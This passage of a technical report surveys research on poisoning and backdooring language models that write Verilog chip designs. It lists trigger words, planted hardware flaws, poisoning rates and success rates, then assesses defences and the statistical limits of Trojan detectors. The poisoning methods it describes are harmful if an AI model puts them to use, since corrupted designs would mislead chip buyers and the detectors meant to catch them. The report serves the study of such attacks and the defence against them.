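In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate the attack on a model that writes chip designs. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on public Verilog code in which 4% to 5% of the samples were poisoned. The literature calls the activating word a trigger, but this report uses "cue" to avoid confusion with the trigger circuit inside a Trojan.

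They chose cues that are rare in Verilog code, so that the model would seldom misbehave by accident. In their five case studies, the cue was a word in the request, a word in a comment, a module name, a signal name or a coding construct:

- The word "arithmetic" made the model write a slower type of adder that still gave correct sums.
- The words "simple" and "secure" led to a priority encoder with a wrong output for one input pattern.
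- The module name "robust" produced an arbiter (a circuit that shares a resource among several users) that always granted access to the same user when the requests were 1101.
- The signal name "writefifo" produced a buffer that dropped any byte equal to AA in hexadecimal.
- The keyword "negedge" produced a memory that returned a fixed wrong value at one address.

The researchers write that the corrupted model added the memory flaw "systematically and reliably", but they give no success rate. They ran VerilogEval on the arbiter and buffer models, which scored 0.97 and 0.95 times as high as the clean model. They conclude that the benchmark didn't detect the attack, but they note that VerilogEval has few requests with rare words, so the corrupted models probably wrote mostly clean code during the test. The scores show that a buyer can't recognise a corrupted model by its benchmark results, but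 not whether a test program would catch the flawed designs.

Ordinary tests should catch most of these payloads. A hundred random request patterns would include 1101 more than 99% of the time, and a thousand random bytes would include AA about 98% of the time. FANCI, which searches for rarely used logic, would probably miss both, because a comparison of four or eight bits stays above its usual threshold. Mankali and colleagues focused on the cues rather than on rarer payloads, noting that an attacker could use known hardware Trojans instead.

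Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, measured how often the attack works. They fine-tuned three models of about seven billion parameters, with 5% of the training examples poisoned, and put a cue in every benchmark request. The cues were the meaningless token "cf", the sentence "Make sure the code is correct" and the word "security". With no defence, 82% to 100% of the outputs contained the planted flaw. The rate rose with the share of poisoned examples, and for one model it averaged 45.5% at 1% and 97% at 10%.

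This time the test programs ran on flawed code, and the pass rates stayed about the same or rose. The planted flaw is two lines that copy an input into a variable, with an instruction to the synthesis program not to delete it. The copy doesn't affect any output, so functional tests can't detect it. The researchers say that it could leak information through a side channel, but they don't demonstrate a leak. The lines also use no clock, so synthesis would turn the "covert register" into a plain wire that stores nothing. Krieg would probably have marked the flaw as not malicious. The experiment shows that a model can learn to add a chosen piece of code in response to a trigger, but it is weaker evidence about whether tests would miss harmful code.

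Two later experiments came from a laboratory at the University of Central Florida. For *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026), the researchers used ChatGPT to expand a set of 70 Trojans from Trust-Hub and other studies to 2,500. For RTLGuard, a larger model inserted Trojans into clean designs, and 8,000 of the 10,000 training examples contained Trojans.

| Experiment | Poisoned share of training data | Planted flaw | How often it appeared | VerilogEval pass rate, clean model → corrupted model |
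|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mankali and colleagues | 4–5% | wrong output for one value, or a slower adder | no rate given | falls by 3–5% of its value |
| Yang and colleagues | 5% | unused copy of an input | 82–100% | 35–42% → 35–47% |
| *SafeTune* | not stated | Trojans derived from Trust-Hub and other sets | 94–96% | no clean model for comparison |
| *RTLGuard* | 80% | Trojans of four types | 68–94% | 32–57% → 18–29% |

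Standard checks would have revealed the corruption in RTLGuard, because the models lost between 40% and 57% of their pass rate. An attacker trying to stay hidden would poison far fewer examples. The paper also doesn't name a cue for inserting Trojans, and four in five examples were infected, so the models may have learned to add Trojans to every design.

A language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, judged which RTLGuard outputs contained a Trojan. For one repaired model, a second judge from another model family gave the same infection rate, 12%, and people who inspected a selection of the outputs agreed with more than 90% of the labels. But Rezakhani and colleagues don't report how often the judge flagged the models' outputs before the models were corrupted, so some of the counted Trojans may be false alarms or ordinary mistakes.

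### Can the damage be filtered out?

SafeTune is the most direct test of a Trojan detector in this setting. The researchers trained a graph neural network on 1,000 examples, then used it to remove infected designs from a separate set of 1,000 before fine-tuning. The Trojans in both sets came from the same pool of 2,500, which should have made detection easy. The researchers also replaced each request with the safest of several paraphrases.

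This barely helped. The share of outputs containing the flaw fell from 94% to 91% for one model and from 96% to 94% for the other. Either the detector missed many infected designs, or a few were enough to teach the models to produce the flaw. The paper doesn't give the detector's hit rate. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the flaw appeared less than half the time when 1% of the examples were poisoned. This suggests that considerably more than 1% remained here, though the models and Trojans differ.

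Rewording each request before passing it to the corrupted model worked better, lowering the rates to 37% and 40%. Combining both measures lowered them to 33% and 37%. Trojans in the PIC processor design survived most often, at 72% and 64%.

RTLGuard repairs the model after the attack, using a small model trained on trusted code as a teacher. The corrupted model learns from clean examples and from the teacher's predictions and internal representations. For the smaller Qwen model, this lowered the infection rate from 91% to 16%, compared with 30% for fine-tuning on the clean examples alone.

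Yang and colleagues leave the model unchanged and alter how it picks each word. A small second model strips the request down to its functional requirements, such as "8-bit synchronous counter". The code model then scores every possible next word twice, once for the full request and once for the stripped one, and combines the scores:

combined = stripped + w × (full − stripped), where w = e^(−βD)

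D measures how far the two sets of scores differ, and β is a setting, normally 1.5. If the scores agree, D is 0, w is 1 and the full request counts as usual. If D is 1, w falls to 0.22, and if D is 3, w falls to 0.01, so the cue has almost no influence. This method cut the share of outputs with the flaw to about 2% without lowering the pass rate. It depends on the cue being a word that doesn't change the circuit's function. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could disguise the cue as a requirement, such as special handling of one input value, but they didn't test this.

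### What changes for a detector

The first difference is that there may be no golden model. A company that has an AI system write a new block from a written specification has no earlier version to compare it with. Some teams do have a reference. Verkor.io could use the RISC-V reference simulator, and Mankali and colleagues point out that design teams often check code against their own reference model. SafeTune was designed to work without a golden model. A company could also have two unrelated AI models write the same block and use a formal tool to look for differences. Each version would serve as a substitute golden model for the other, but the comparison would find only flaws that the two AI models don't share, and this idea is untested.

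The second difference is the style of the code. The best evidence that style matters is indirect. Classifiers trained on some Trust-Hub hosts lost about half their F1 score on an unfamiliar host, and *TrojanGYM* describes the original GNN4TJ as unreliable on Trojans written by language models. Neither result shows how often a detector would raise a false alarm on clean AI-written code. The risk of false alarms may be greatest for detectors such as TrojanLoC, which may have learned to recognise a language model's edits and could therefore flag every AI-written design, infected or not. This argument is also untested, but running the detector on a few thousand clean AI-written designs would settle it.

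The third concern is that the checker may overlook the same flaws as the designer. Cadence's agents write both the design and its tests. NVIDIA reports that its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, working inside an agent, averaged a 97.1% pass rate on nine categories of a Verilog benchmark. These include writing designs, test inputs, checkers and assertions, so one model can both write a design and test it.

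Suppose a model designing chips misreads 10% of specifications. If a separate tester independently misreads 10%, both will be wrong about only 1% of them, and the tester will expose most of the designer's errors. If the same model writes the tests and repeats each misreading, all the errors pass. A deterministic simulator doesn't solve this, because it only compares the design with the expected behavior written into the test.

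Models from different companies may have learned hardware design from much the same small public collection of code, which is a reason to expect them to make some of the same mistakes. *SecureRAG-RTL* (2026) notes that code models learn mostly from repositories dominated by C, Python and Java, in which hardware languages are severely underrepresented. Zalcberg, in *AI tools*, adds that almost all commercial RTL code is proprietary. Neither source measures how often two models fail on the same design.

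### What a clean result supports

Suppose that a company plants 60 flaws in AI-written designs and its detector finds them all. If the detector's true miss rate is m, and the flaws are independent, the chance of seeing no misses among n flaws is

(1 − m)ⁿ

To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05 and solve for m:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

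For n = 60, m is 4.9%. A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 5%.

| Flaws planted, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to GPT-4o's perfect score on the 14 GHOST designs. A single miss among 60 flaws would raise the upper limit on the miss rate from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

The calculation assumes that the 60 flaws are 60 independent tests. If they are variations on five Trojans, and the detector either finds or misses every variation of a Trojan, the company has effectively run five tests, and the limit is 45%.

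It also applies only to flaws drawn from the same population as the 60. TrojanLoC's F1 of 0.99 has the same limit, because its test designs came from the same generator as its training designs. A company might inspect 60 designs from a corrupted model, find no flaws, and correctly conclude that fewer than 5% of the model's designs for similar requests are flawed. If none of the 60 requests contained the cue, the model could still add the flaw to 90% of the designs whose requests contain it.

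Even a correct limit doesn't apply to a deliberate attacker, who chooses the flaw instead of drawing one at random.

The chance that a design is flawed despite a clean report depends partly on how many mistakes the detector misses. Suppose that 20% of an AI system's designs contain a serious mistake and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean designs. After a clean report, the chance of a mistake is 1.3% if the detector misses 5% of the mistakes, and 11.6% if it misses half of them, as the fuzzers did with injected processor bugs. The miss rate therefore has to be measured on ordinary mistakes. A company that relies on a 5% miss rate from a test on Trojans could underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of nine if the detector misses half of the ordinary mistakes.

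### Matching the test to the source of the flaw

| Source of the flaw | Suitable test material | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | the AI system's own failed designs, plus injected bugs | the average detection rate, if each type of mistake appears as often as in practice |
| Corrupted model | designs from a model that researchers corrupted on purpose, and from a clean copy of it | the share of infected designs found, and the false-alarm rate |
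| Deliberate insertion | flaws that someone with access to the detector selects, including flaws disguised as mistakes | an upper limit on the worst-case detection rate |

Failed designs are easy to collect. The smaller Qwen model in RTLGuard failed 68% of the VerilogEval problems, or about 106 designs in one run. Some of these may not compile, and the benchmark's tests have already caught the rest, so a detector that found them all would add little. Designs that pass a short test but fail a much longer one would be harder to detect. Injected bugs like those in *Encarsia* can supplement these, but they are modeled on people's mistakes, and AI systems may make different mistakes in different proportions.

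Material for the second row already exists, since Mankali's group published its poisoned and clean training samples and Yang's group published its models. Someone could run FANCI, GNN4TJ and an ordinary test program on the same corrupted outputs. The test would also need the clean copy, because without it a detector that reacts to the model's style would appear to have found the flaw. The score would still cover only the cues and flaws that researchers thought of.

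For deliberate insertion, the tester has to let the attacker adapt, as ATTRITION and TrojanGYM do, and then confirm that each flaw works.

These tests are still optional in the research on corrupted models. Yang and colleagues recommend three layers of defence for safety-critical chips: their decoding method, functional tests, and formal verification with Trojan detection after synthesis. Their paper and those on RTL-Breaker, SafeTune and RTLGuard cite no standard, regulator or agency that requires such tests, though a requirement may still exist. The autonomy levels that Cadence and Synopsys advertise describe how much of the work an agent does, not how many flaws its checks would miss, and Tom's Hardware found no common standard behind them.
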